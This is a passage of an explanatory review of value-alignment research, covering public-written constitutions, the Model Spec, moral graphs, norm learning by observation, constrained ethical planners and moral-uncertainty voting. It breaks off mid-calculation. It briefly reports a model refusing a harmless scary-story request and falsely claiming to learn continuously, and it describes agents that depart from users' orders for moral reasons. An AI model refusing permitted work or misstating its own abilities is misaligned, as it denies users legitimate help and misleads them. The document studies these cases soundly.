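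The Collective Intelligence Project alone moderated the statements and removed about three-quarters of them. Many were duplicates or nonsense. Others were requests that the moderators considered impossible, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", though that is less obviously impossible now that models can act as agents. Merging duplicates also meant that an idea submitted by ten people counted no more than one submitted by a single person, and Anthropic was unsure whether this was right.

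Engineering decisions also shaped the models. Both were trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic calls a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. Training the first versions of both models favored harmlessness so strongly that they answered "hey" with an apology for their earlier harmful responses. The researchers fixed this by giving the harmlessness comparisons less weight. Participants didn't vote on that weight, though it may have affected users more than most of the 75 principles did, because it helps determine the balance between caution and helpfulness in every conversation.

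### Judging cases instead of principles

OpenAI instead compared the public's judgments with its existing principles, which are in the Model Spec, a long public document about how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts on which reasonable people might disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained the ranking. They didn't have to read the Model Spec. A language model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

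People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The ranking model had previously been trained on human preference data, so its rankings may match people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec. This makes the 80% figure an imperfect measure of support for the document.

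OpenAI then had to turn opinions about cases into rules. In one version, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they improved agreement. In another, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. The researcher was slower but noticed things the model missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The staff didn't ask participants whether the proposed rules captured what they had meant.

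The staff had a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal. Someone judging a single persuasive political message may see no harm in it, and may not consider the effect of a model writing millions of them. But because the staff could reject popular proposals, the company still made the decisions, with the public as an adviser.

### Asking which value is wiser

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to collect people's values, which are more specific than principles and more general than rankings. They define values as the criteria people use when choosing, excluding those that are merely useful. For example, if you are choosing a restaurant in which to reconnect with an old friend, you need it to be open, but you value being able to talk intimately there.

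The process begins with a question that a user might ask a chatbot, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion. The language model GPT-4 interviews each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to when answering. If the participant offers a slogan, GPT-4 asks about the concern behind it or choices the participant has made. It then writes a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant can edit.

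Next, GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants judge whether the person in each story became wiser. If most of them agree, an arrow links the old value to the new one for that kind of situation. The values and arrows form a "moral graph". PageRank, an algorithm for ranking items in a network, then finds the wisest values. A value ranks higher if people judge it wiser than another value that was itself judged wiser than others.

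In a trial with 500 Americans and three questions, the process produced 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value ended up in a fair position. The researchers also ran two Polis processes for comparison, and participants rated the moral graph higher on every question about legitimacy. On the abortion question, "Informed Autonomy" was the most common value among women who had considered an abortion. As more people took part, it rose to the top of the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. This suggests that the method can identify relevant experience without anyone naming experts in advance, though it is only one example.

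The main weakness is that the researchers told GPT-4 to write stories in which the change of values looks like a gain in wisdom, so participants may partly have been judging how convincing the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this. The graph also has little more than one arrow per value, so most pairs of values were never linked directly. And the researchers had not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial can't show whether doing so leads to better answers.

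### Representing a whole population

Another approach is to keep the disagreement and report it fairly. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use a language model to write a few statements that together represent a population. With 100 people and five statements, the program first searches for a statement that some group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds this statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. If the language model made no errors, no 20 people could all rate some other statement at or above a certain level while each rated their assigned statement below it. In a trial about abortion policy, 84 of 100 new participants felt that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was nearly as high, at 78, when the researchers just asked GPT-4o for five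 statements. In a follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extend the guarantee to language models that make errors, but call the earlier system largely a proof of concept. A list of conflicting statements suits a chatbot that describes the range of opinion, but is less useful when the chatbot must either help with a request or refuse.

All these projects draw conclusions about many people and situations from a small sample. Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, uses learning theory to work out how large the sample must be. Each piece of data is one person's opinion on one yes-or-no issue. A "candidate" is a complete set of answers that the final system could give. With probability 1 − δ, every candidate's approval in the sample is within ε of its approval in the population if the sample size is at least

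(c / ε²) × V × (log V + log 1/ε + log 1/δ)

Here c is a constant and V, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the candidates are. It is the largest number of issues on which the candidates could together give every possible combination of answers. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula, so a sample large enough for a town is also large enough for a country. But halving the error takes at least four times as much data, and more flexible candidates need more data. A language model is very flexible, so it could match the sampled opinions closely and still differ from public opinion outside the sample.

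The result also requires the issues to be a random sample, drawn in proportion to their importance. OpenAI selected its prompts deliberately, and Anthropic used prompts that didn't suit all of the public's principles. Recruiting more people would not fix either problem. Qiu also proves that versions of Arrow's theorem apply when there are three or more options per issue.

### Who writes the principles in 2026

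At OpenAI, employees write the models' principles. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The public can comment through feedback forms, published criticism and surveys, and OpenAI credits this feedback with many changes since 2024. In February 2025, OpenAI described pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted to consider much broader public input. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution Claude was using when the company reported its experiment in 2023.

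The Model Spec deals with conflicts more directly than the public's constitution does. Every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and when two conflict, the one with more authority takes precedence. A user can override the default rule against abuse by asking for an insulting comedy roast, but can't override the safety rules to get help with a bomb. OpenAI is least likely to accept public proposals about the rules with the most authority.

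### Broad agreement and vague principles

Klingefjord and colleagues argue that principles with broad support tend to be vague. The constitution does include principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable." The scoring formula favors vague wording because every added detail gives somebody a reason to disagree. Their own evidence is slightly unfair, though, since one of the comments they list as a shared value, "The AI should not give advice", did not make it into the constitution.

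Vague principles can be useful. *C3AI* cites earlier research in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, though specific principles gave finer control. The greater problem with vague principles is that they reduce accountability. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions.

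Principles written by the public can lead a model to respond badly. One principle in the public's constitution favours the response that is "least scary", and the model trained on it refused a request for a very scary story about death. Another favours responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the model claimed to be learning continuously, although the constitution also favours truthful responses. Huang and colleagues say they left such trade-offs to the model, and that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

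This weakens the claim to legitimacy but doesn't defeat it. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument that people who disagree about principles may still accept the result of a fair procedure. In their project, everyone could vote and propose statements on equal terms, which is more of a say than most chatbot users have. But someone can agree that AI shouldn't be scary without agreeing to a ban on horror stories. The public approves the wording of a principle, and much of what matters to users depends on how the model applies it.

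Asking the public about conflicts between principles would help. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of a model's behaviour and letting them discuss the principles before they vote. OpenAI's participants judged examples one at a time, without weighing one principle against another. A panel could compare several versions of a model, each trained with a different weight on harmlessness, and vote on which one the company should release.

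## Learning norms by watching others act

Most of the rules people live by are unwritten, so a written constitution will leave many of them out. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a new care home employee who has to find out where to walk without disturbing the residents, when to change the television channel and how people queue for snacks. The employee learns most of this by watching, and several research groups have tried to build agents that do the same.

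### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from someone's actions to the rewards that would explain them. Suppose a gardener always walks round a flower bed, although cutting across it would save ten steps. If each step costs 1 point, stepping on the flowers must cost the gardener at least 10. A program looks for the rewards that make all the observed actions as likely as possible, usually assuming that

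P(action) ∝ e^(β × expected return of the action)

where β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best action. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the scores multiplied by β.

According to *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed that AI systems learn human values by observing behaviour, because written rules seemed too rigid. This is difficult because people's mistakes are often systematic, so the program has to infer those mistakes as well as what people want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Even a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out that a person always chooses the opposite of what they want.

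Another obstacle is the cost of recording people who are doing the agent's exact job. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use records of people doing anything at all. The designer writes a reward for the task, such as shopping, and the program adjusts it wherever the agent departs from what nearly everyone does:

- If people almost never take an action in some state, and the agent is likelier to take it than they are, the agent pays a penalty for it.
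- If people nearly always take an action, and the agent is less likely to take it, the agent earns a bonus for it.
- In all other cases the reward stays the same.

The bonus or penalty is a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's choices and people's choices in that state, so it shrinks as the agent behaves more like them. Wu and Lin call this method ethics shaping. It assumes that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever their goals.

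In one test, a robot had to cross a room of 100 squares to fetch some milk, with 48,620 shortest routes to choose from. Sixteen babies were on the floor, five of them crying, but the task reward depended only on the steps and the milk. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid the quiet babies. It also comforted more of the crying ones than the people in the records did, because it could plan a whole route while they reacted only to babies next to them. In two driving tests, agents with ethics shaping hit fewer injured cats and rescued more elderly people from traffic than ordinary agents did, with about as many collisions.

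However, the people in the records were simulated. In the room with the babies, they wandered at random and, 95% of the time, followed ethical rules that Wu and Lin had written. The tests show that an agent can recover rules that researchers have put into the data. Real records also contain habits that have nothing to do with ethics. If nearly everyone leaves a building by the left-hand door, ethics shaping will penalise an agent for using the right-hand one. It will also teach an agent to speed if nearly everyone in the records drives a little too fast.

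### What behaviour doesn't reveal

We can't tell from the gardener's detour whether the gardener would cross the flower bed to save 20 steps or would never cross it. Arnold and colleagues object that a norm can work like a taboo, which matters mainly because nobody breaks it. An agent that infers rewards from behaviour learns what people do but not why, so it can't distinguish a taboo from a mild dislike. It also can't control which situations it sees. Arnold and colleagues argue that people have norms precisely so that nobody needs to try the worst actions to learn that they are wrong.

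They also prove a narrower point about norms that depend on the past. In a version of their example, a hospital robot shuttles between a pharmacy and a ward through a corridor. In the corridor, it must continue to the ward if it came from the pharmacy, and to the pharmacy if it came from the ward. If the state records only the robot's current location, then for any reward there is a best policy that always makes the same move in the corridor, which breaks one of the norms.

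Adding the robot's previous location to the state solves the problem in this case. But the designer can't use inverse reinforcement learning to work out what to add. An agent that recorded its entire history would never be in the same state twice, so it couldn't generalise from anything it had seen.

Agents can also learn bad norms from the behavior they watch. In a simulated shop, a trinket costs 30 points and is worth 60 to the agent, and an agent that gets caught stealing loses 100. Buying the trinket earns 30 points, while stealing it earns, on average, 60 minus 100 times the chance of getting caught. Stealing therefore earns more than buying whenever that chance is below 30%, and an agent that learns by watching others steal will learn to steal too.

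Wu and Lin reply that most people don't steal, so records of many people with different goals will mostly show honest behaviour. This is reasonable for theft but less so for a widespread prejudice. Their reply about history is weaker. They suggest updating the records for each state as new ones arrive, so that the agent stops following norms that people have dropped. This helps when norms change over the years, but the robot in the corridor needs information about where it was a moment ago.

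Arnold and colleagues prefer to store norms as explicit logical rules. An agent could learn these rules from examples or spoken instructions, and people could inspect and correct them.

### Assuming that norms are shared

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, build an agent that learns explicit rules by watching others. The designer supplies a list of candidate rules. These include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and obligations, such as a cleaner's duty to clean the river within 20 steps once more than 30% of it is dirty. Each rule is a yes-or-no test of an agent's history, so it can refer to the past, which addresses the corridor problem.

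The agent assumes that everybody else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own interests. This assumption is false when the others are still learning too, but it saves the agent a lot of work because it doesn't have to guess what each neighbour believes about the norms and can treat all their behaviour as evidence about a single set of norms. The strongest evidence comes from neighbours who pass up something they would normally want.

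For each candidate, the agent plans on its neighbours' behalf to work out how they would act if that norm were in force. It then updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

new probability of the norm ∝ P(observed action if the norm holds) × old probability

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 that there is a norm against picking apples from a certain tree. A hungry neighbour passes the tree without picking 95% of the time if the norm holds and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After three passes, the probability is

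(0.1 × 0.95³) / (0.1 × 0.95³ + 0.9 × 0.2³) = 0.0857 / 0.0929 ≈ 0.92

The learner's probability that there is a norm against picking apples rises from 0.1 to 0.35, then to 0.71 and 0.92, as three hungry neighbours in turn leave the apples alone. If a fourth hungry neighbour picks one, the probability drops to 0.43, because picking is 16 times as likely without the norm.

The calculation goes wrong if the neighbours have just eaten and the learner doesn't know it. Suppose a neighbour who isn't hungry passes the tree 95% of the time whether or not there is a norm. Three passes are then no evidence of a norm, so the probability should stay at 0.1. A learner that wrongly assumes the neighbours are hungry still reaches 0.92, and a few more passes will convince it to leave good apples on the tree. A learner that makes the opposite mistake, thinking a hungry neighbour is full, can miss a real norm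 because it doesn't count the neighbour's restraint as evidence.

It is safer for the learner to treat each neighbour's hunger as uncertain. If it gives each neighbour a 50% chance of being hungry, seeing three different neighbours pass by raises the probability of the norm to 0.33. Seeing the same neighbour pass by three times in quick succession raises it only to 0.18, because all three passes could be explained by that neighbour not being hungry. A hundred more such passes would leave it at 0.18.

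Once a norm's probability reaches 0.95, the agent complies with it. Normally the agent plans how to collect the most apples, counting each apple as a gain of 1 point and each prohibited move as a loss of 1 point. When an obligation applies, the agent stops collecting apples and plans how to fulfil it. If several apply, it fulfils them in the order they arose.

This only partly answers Arnold and colleagues. The agent has explicit rules, but the penalty for breaking each prohibition is the same, so the agent doesn't learn which ones people would never break. A designer could raise the penalty, but would have to decide by how much.

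### A society of apple pickers

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the agent in a simulated society that lives on apples. Apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and more slowly when the river is dirty. Each agent is a cleaner, a farmer or an "egalitarian", and agents in different roles look different. Three experienced agents, one in each role, followed two prohibitions and three obligations. A fourth agent, also an egalitarian, started with a probability of 0.05 for each of 68 candidate norms. Each condition had 13 runs of 300 steps.

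The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods took millions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because the newcomer's list of candidate norms already contained the right ones. The newcomer had trouble learning that farmers must pay the cleaner, and its average confidence in that norm was only 0.4 at the end. Farmers had to chase the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer took these failures as evidence that they had no such duty.

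A bigger problem was that it inferred many rules that nobody held:

| Norms the society followed | Share of these that the newcomer learned | Share of the newcomer's norms that were real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 6% |
| 3 | 83% | 18% |
| 5 | 83% | 32% |

There were five real norms, so these averages mean the newcomer got roughly four right and made up about nine. The share of its norms that were real fell from 47% after 75 steps of watching to 32% by the end.

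Some of the mistakes resemble the one about hunger. The cleaners never let the river get very dirty, so the newcomer never saw anyone walking beside a very dirty river and concluded that walking was wrong when more than 55% of it was dirty. Other mistakes are fairly harmless. A cleaner who must clean the river when it is 30% dirty must also clean it at 40%, but the program counts these as separate norms. It also updates each candidate norm separately, so it can't account for one norm already explaining the evidence for another.

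Societies with all five norms collected more apples than societies with none, and far fewer of their fields dried up. Cleaning the river made the most difference, while the rule against picking where apples were scarce had little effect. These results are good evidence that the norms were useful, but weaker evidence about learning, because three of the four agents already knew the norms and there was no comparison with a newcomer that ignored them.

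Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether norms would outlast the agents who started them by giving six agents limited lifespans and replacing each one that died with a novice in the same role. The prohibition on picking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations died out even when agents lived for 600. Each novice had only one other agent from which to learn its role's duties. The agents in this experiment also redrew the set of norms they followed every ten steps, so they often abandoned a duty halfway through.

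In the final experiment, three agents started with no norms, watched each other, tried out possible rules and gradually came to believe in the same ones. Many of these rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents that can discuss how to behave, warns against treating similar behaviour as proof of a norm. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan avoid this mistake by measuring what their agents believe. No agent was punished in any of these experiments, and each was built to want to comply, which is easier to arrange for machines than for people.

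### How people infer norms

Li and colleagues tested people and language models on the same task. A newcomer enters a simulated place, such as a café or a post office, where 6 to 10 characters follow a hidden norm. The norms are arbitrary, such as leaving by a particular door or queuing in a zigzag, so that nobody can guess them from experience. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red X appears on them for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the norm and must then run errands without breaking it.

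Fifty people each tried two norms. The best person on each norm succeeded in 88% of the tests on average, which shows that people can do the task but not how well most of them do it. Most participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes. This is similar to how Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent learns, although the agent learns only by watching and chooses from a list of 68 candidate norms, which the participants did not have.

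People also infer norms that don't exist. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) describes research showing that children copy adults' pointless actions because they mistake them for norms. But children copy less when they would lose something by copying. The apple-picking newcomer has no such check, because it considers what it would lose by following a norm only after deciding that the norm exists.

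### Language models as newcomers

Language models already know a great many norms from the text they learned from. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that they predict such norms better than individual people do. They are much worse at picking up new ones. Li and colleagues counted how often each newcomer finished its errands without breaking the hidden norm:

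| Newcomer | Success |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% |

Stronger models have appeared since, so the scores may be out of date. The gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's two scores is more informative, because it shows that the model could follow the norms well enough but had trouble finding out what they were.

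The models learned mainly from their own violations, less from other characters' violations and hardly at all from good behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol held the belief that nobody should move within six squares of a member of another group. It kept this belief after observing 173 such moves go unpunished, but revised it as soon as it was punished itself. A learner using Bayes' rule would have dropped the belief after a handful of those moves. Extra training raised a small model's success on norms it hadn't trained on from 0% to 13.7%, but the model still barely learned from others.

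Wynn and colleagues give newcomers less information. A language model joins a group of models discussing exam questions, and the group replies "No response." unless the newcomer's messages follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Newcomers that could only review past discussions rarely learned the rule. They did much better with an extra component that analyzed the group's messages and edited the newcomer's own, but this component also copied habits of individual members that the group didn't enforce.

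The newcomer kept copying others even when doing so hurt its performance. The researchers capped its messages at 200 words and gave some group members long-winded habits, such as starting each answer with a sonnet. With the strongest component they tested, correct answers and compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half.

Li and colleagues found less blind copying. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other characters an irrelevant habit. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and still scored perfectly on six of the eight. The different kinds of feedback probably explain part of the contrast. A red X shows exactly who did something wrong and when, while silence, which is usually closer to real disapproval, could be a reaction to anything in a message. Li and colleagues also chose norms that the model already found easy.

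The two approaches could complement each other. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agent can learn only the norms on its list, and they suggest that a language model could identify plausible norms or judge whether an action complies with one. Bayesian updating would then draw on the good behaviour that language models do not use.

### Norms instead of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. A reward fitted to someone's preferences can work for a narrow job such as buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality. It works less well for a general assistant, because what people want changes over time and between situations, and sometimes would hurt others. In those cases, the assistant needs a standard for what to do that the preferences don't supply.

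An agent's role can supply a standard for its behavior. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A good assistant admits when it isn't sure what the user wants, leaves hard personal choices to the user and may refuse to harm other people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already work this way without saying so. An annotator who picks the more helpful of two answers is applying a standard for assistants, and might personally enjoy the other answer more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give the example of a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most users might want one, but a norm could let the copyright holders refuse.

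They also think norms are more practical because an agent has to learn a limited set of rules instead of everybody's preferences about everything. People who will never agree on how to rank all possible outcomes may still agree on rules for one kind of system. Companies don't have to care equally about everyone, as long as each company gains from rules that all of them follow.

An agent that learns norms by watching people would pick up an oppressive norm as readily as a useful one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that many social norms are oppressive, and they argue that AI should follow norms that people could fairly agree to, which aren't always the ones people follow now. This is a good answer, but it makes watching much less useful, because behaviour shows only which norms people already follow.

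Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that agents could rely on learned rules in familiar situations, adjust them in new ones and negotiate new norms when it is worth the effort. But this arrangement would leave an unjust norm in place if it were familiar. Julia Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, argues that we need to know the reasons behind a proposed norm before we can judge whether it should be a norm. Asking the people affected would help, but she warns that it could widen existing inequalities, since some communities are better equipped than others to hold such discussions.

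Norms can also conflict. Arnold and colleagues point out that opening a fire hydrant to put out a fire may break emergency limits on water use during a drought. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents would deal with whichever obligation came up first, even if it was less urgent. A learner could in principle infer people's priorities from what they do first when two norms clash, but it might have to wait a long time to observe a particular clash.

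Assigning norms to roles doesn't remove the conflicts. Nurses may learn to give more weight to speaking up for patients, and doctors to accurate diagnosis, and a hospital system has to work with both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that if the people involved can't agree on the system's norms, it should use norms those people would agree to if they negotiated. Somebody then has to predict how that negotiation would end, and nurses and doctors may well predict different outcomes.

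## A planner that must obey a moral principle

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's apple pickers would break a learned prohibition for two extra apples. *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021) describes a planner that can't make such trades. The developer states a moral principle as a condition, and the planner looks for the policy that does the task best among those that meet it.

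### A task, a context and a principle

The system has three parts. The task model is an ordinary MDP. For a self-driving car, it would include a map, the speed limits and the time each road takes, but nothing about right and wrong. The ethical context holds the information that matters morally, such as which speeds are dangerous near pedestrians. The moral principle is a test that takes a whole policy and returns yes or no. The planner then solves this problem:

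maximise the expected return of π, among the policies π that pass the test

Svegliato and colleagues give two reasons not to simply add moral penalties to the reward. A small change in the reward can cause a large and unexpected change in behaviour. Using a single reward also requires deciding, for example, how much danger to pedestrians a minute saved is worth, and there may be no sensible answer.

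Many earlier systems use an "ethical governor", which checks each action just before the agent takes it. A governor can stop a car from speeding past a school, but it may let the car turn onto a street where every later option is bad. A planner that tests whole policies can avoid that turn.

The planner finds the best policy using visit counts μ(s, a), the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. The expected return is the sum of each count multiplied by its reward. If the moral principle is also a linear constraint on these counts, the problem is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly.

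### Forbidden states, duties and exemplars

Svegliato and colleagues offer three principles, each named after an ethical theory.

| Principle | What the developer supplies | Which policies pass |
|---|---|---|
| Divine command theory | A set of forbidden states | Those with no chance of entering a forbidden state |
| Prima facie duties | Duties, a penalty for neglecting each one, and a tolerance τ | Those with an expected total penalty of at most τ |
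| Virtue ethics | Records of exemplary conduct | Those that only do what an exemplar did in the same state |

In symbols, let T(s, a, s′) be the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. The first principle requires T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every forbidden state f. For the second, the expected penalty from state s onwards is

J(s) = Σ T(s, π(s), s′) × [penalties for duties neglected in s′ + J(s′)]

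where the sum runs over all next states s′. The average of J over the possible starting states must not exceed τ. The third principle requires that, for every state s, some exemplar took the action π(s) in s.

The researchers say these simplified versions of the theories may miss nuances, and they do miss a lot. The first principle doesn't require a god, since anybody could write the list of forbidden states. The third reduces virtue to a lookup table and leaves out the exemplar's reasons. The three are better thought of as useful kinds of constraint than as moral theories. Utilitarianism and Kant's ethics are harder to express this way, partly because the agent has to know whose interests count. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extends the planner to frameworks that need to specify this "moral community".

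### The price of morality

Obeying a moral principle may make the agent worse at its task. Svegliato and colleagues define the price of morality as the largest loss in expected return, across all states, from using the best policy that obeys the principle instead of the best policy overall.

Suppose a car can take a 10-minute route with a duty penalty of 3 or a 14-minute route with no penalty, and the tolerance is 1. If the car must choose a single route, only the slower one is within the tolerance, so the price of morality is 4 minutes.

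The moral principle adds less travel time if the car may choose its route at random. Taking the fast route on a third of trips gives an expected penalty of exactly 1 and an average time of 12 minutes 40 seconds, which is 2 minutes 40 seconds longer than always taking the fast route. The linear program allows random policies, and this one is its solution. The policy meets the tolerance on average, but every trip on the fast route incurs a penalty of three times the tolerance.

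The example also shows why adjusting the reward is awkward. Suppose the developer instead adds w minutes to a route's time for each penalty point. The fast route then counts as 10 + 3w minutes and the slow one as 14. With w at 1.3 the car always takes the fast route, and with w at 1.4 it always takes the slow one. No value of w makes it reliably take the fast route a third of the time.

### Driving through a simulated city

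Svegliato and colleagues tested the planner on three trips through a simulated city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road, the car met light pedestrian traffic 80% of the time and heavy traffic the other 20%. It then chose to drive at the limit or 10 miles per hour above or below it. The table shows the price of morality as a percentage of the unconstrained car's cost, which reflects travel time.

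| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.6 | 15.3 | 20.1 |
| Forbidden states | Also no driving at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.1 | 16.5 | 24.3 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 21.4 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 18.9 |
| Exemplars | Cautious drivers | 21.1 | 22.4 | 27.9 |
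| Exemplars | Cautious drivers who also avoid highways and student areas | 40.9 | 94.4 | 30.3 |

These percentages look high partly because the unconstrained car always breaks the speed limit. On the first trip, most of the 21.1% comes from obeying the law, and slowing down for crowds adds only 6.5 percentage points. Two rows are identical because forbidding certain speeds has the same effect as imitating people who avoid them, so what the developer writes in the ethical context can matter more than the choice of theory.

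The last row doesn't fit the formal definition, which lets a policy copy any exemplar. Adding exemplars can't reduce the car's options under that rule, so it can't raise the price. But the price rose, to 94.4% on one trip, so the experiment presumably required the car to both be cautious and avoid those places.

In a separate study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed a car to follow a precise rule. The car could commit at most one violation per trip on average, by driving at high speed in light pedestrian traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic, and it could never drive at high speed in heavy traffic. Each expert programmed the rule once by editing the reward and once by defining duties. With duties, every policy was optimal and averaged exactly one violation per trip. Most policies from edited rewards were too aggressive or needlessly slow. Defining duties took 24 minutes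 on average, and editing the reward took 45.

The result is believable, given how abruptly behaviour changes with w in the route example. But seven people is a small group, and "at most once on average" is exactly the kind of rule that a tolerance expresses. The experts also didn't have to choose the rule, which in practice might take a developer far longer than 24 minutes.

### When no policy passes

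If roadworks close the slow route and the car has to make the trip, the only remaining policy has a penalty of 3. That exceeds the tolerance of 1, so the planner has no policy to return. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable". They advise the developer to reconsider what the system is for, and perhaps to extend the task model or adjust the ethical context if that is safe. The developer could extend the task model by letting the car stay at home. Raising the tolerance to 3 would also produce a policy, but only by giving up the principle.

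Strict principles easily cause this problem. If every road carries a one-in-a-million chance of a collision and collisions are forbidden states, the car is not allowed to drive at all. The simulations avoided this because their forbidden states concerned the car's speed, which it fully controlled. An agent that copies exemplars has no behavior to copy once it skids into a situation that no exemplar faced.

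A planner that must obey several moral principles at once is more likely to have no acceptable plan. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that when people disagree, a policy could have to satisfy all their principles. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) applies similar tests to the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. The paper's utilitarian test accepts only plans that lead to the best reachable outcome, so the robot must divert the vehicle. Its do-no-harm test rejects plans that cause a bad outcome, so the robot must leave the vehicle alone. A robot that had to pass both tests would have no acceptable plan, because even doing nothing fails the utilitarian test.

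Krarup and colleagues' software can at least show the developer which actions or outcomes made a plan unacceptable. If a user asks why the robot chose one plan over another, the software works out the alternative and compares the two morally. In a user study, these explanations helped people understand the robot's principles.

Somebody also has to decide when a moral obligation should make the agent abandon its task. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) compares an agent that ignores morality with four that can depart from a user's orders for moral reasons. Two of the four combine moral rules with a calculation of outcomes, but one also tries to keep its commitment to the assigned task. That difference alone led to substantially different behaviour. A planner with a hard constraint always puts the principle first, which is reasonable for a ban on dangerous driving but less so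 for a minor duty such as driving smoothly.

### Letting moral theories vote

All this assumes that the developer knows which principle is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) build learning agents that weigh several moral theories. Each theory has its own reward function and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. The designer sets the credences, perhaps after a survey. In their tests, utilitarianism counts all harm, while a rule-based theory they call deontology counts only harm the agent causes.

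The obvious way to combine moral theories is to multiply each theory's reward by its credence and add the results. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness. It works only if the theories' rewards are in the same units. If one theory's rewards are all a million times larger than the others', that theory will determine almost every decision, whatever its credence. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that utilitarianism and deontology share a scale, so they propose that a theory's influence should depend on its credence and not on the size of its rewards.

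The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a separate learner with the same budget of votes. At every step, each learner uses some of its budget to vote for or against the available actions. The agent multiplies each learner's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. The learners train against each other until, ideally, none can do better by voting differently.

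Ecoffet and Lehman tested this on trolley problems in a small grid world. It failed when there was only one decision to make. Each learner cast all its votes for its favourite action, so the theory with the higher credence always won, whether two people or many were on the track. With two dilemmas in a row, the learners saved some votes for higher stakes, which reduced the problem.

The second failure was that Nash voting rarely compromised. In one dilemma, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Diverting the trolley wasn't the best option under either theory, but it was a fair second choice under both. Nash voting almost never chose it. Training was also unstable. Ecoffet and Lehman worry that a learner might steer the agent into situations that make rival learners waste their votes, although they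 didn't test this.

Their other method, variance voting, removes the strategy. It calculates each vote directly from the theory's expected returns Q:

total for action a = Σ credence × (Q of a − average Q over all actions) / spread

The sum runs over the theories, and the spread measures how much a theory's scores typically differ between actions. With ten people on the main track and a credence of 50% in each theory, the dilemma with the large man works out as follows, if it is the only decision the agent ever faces:

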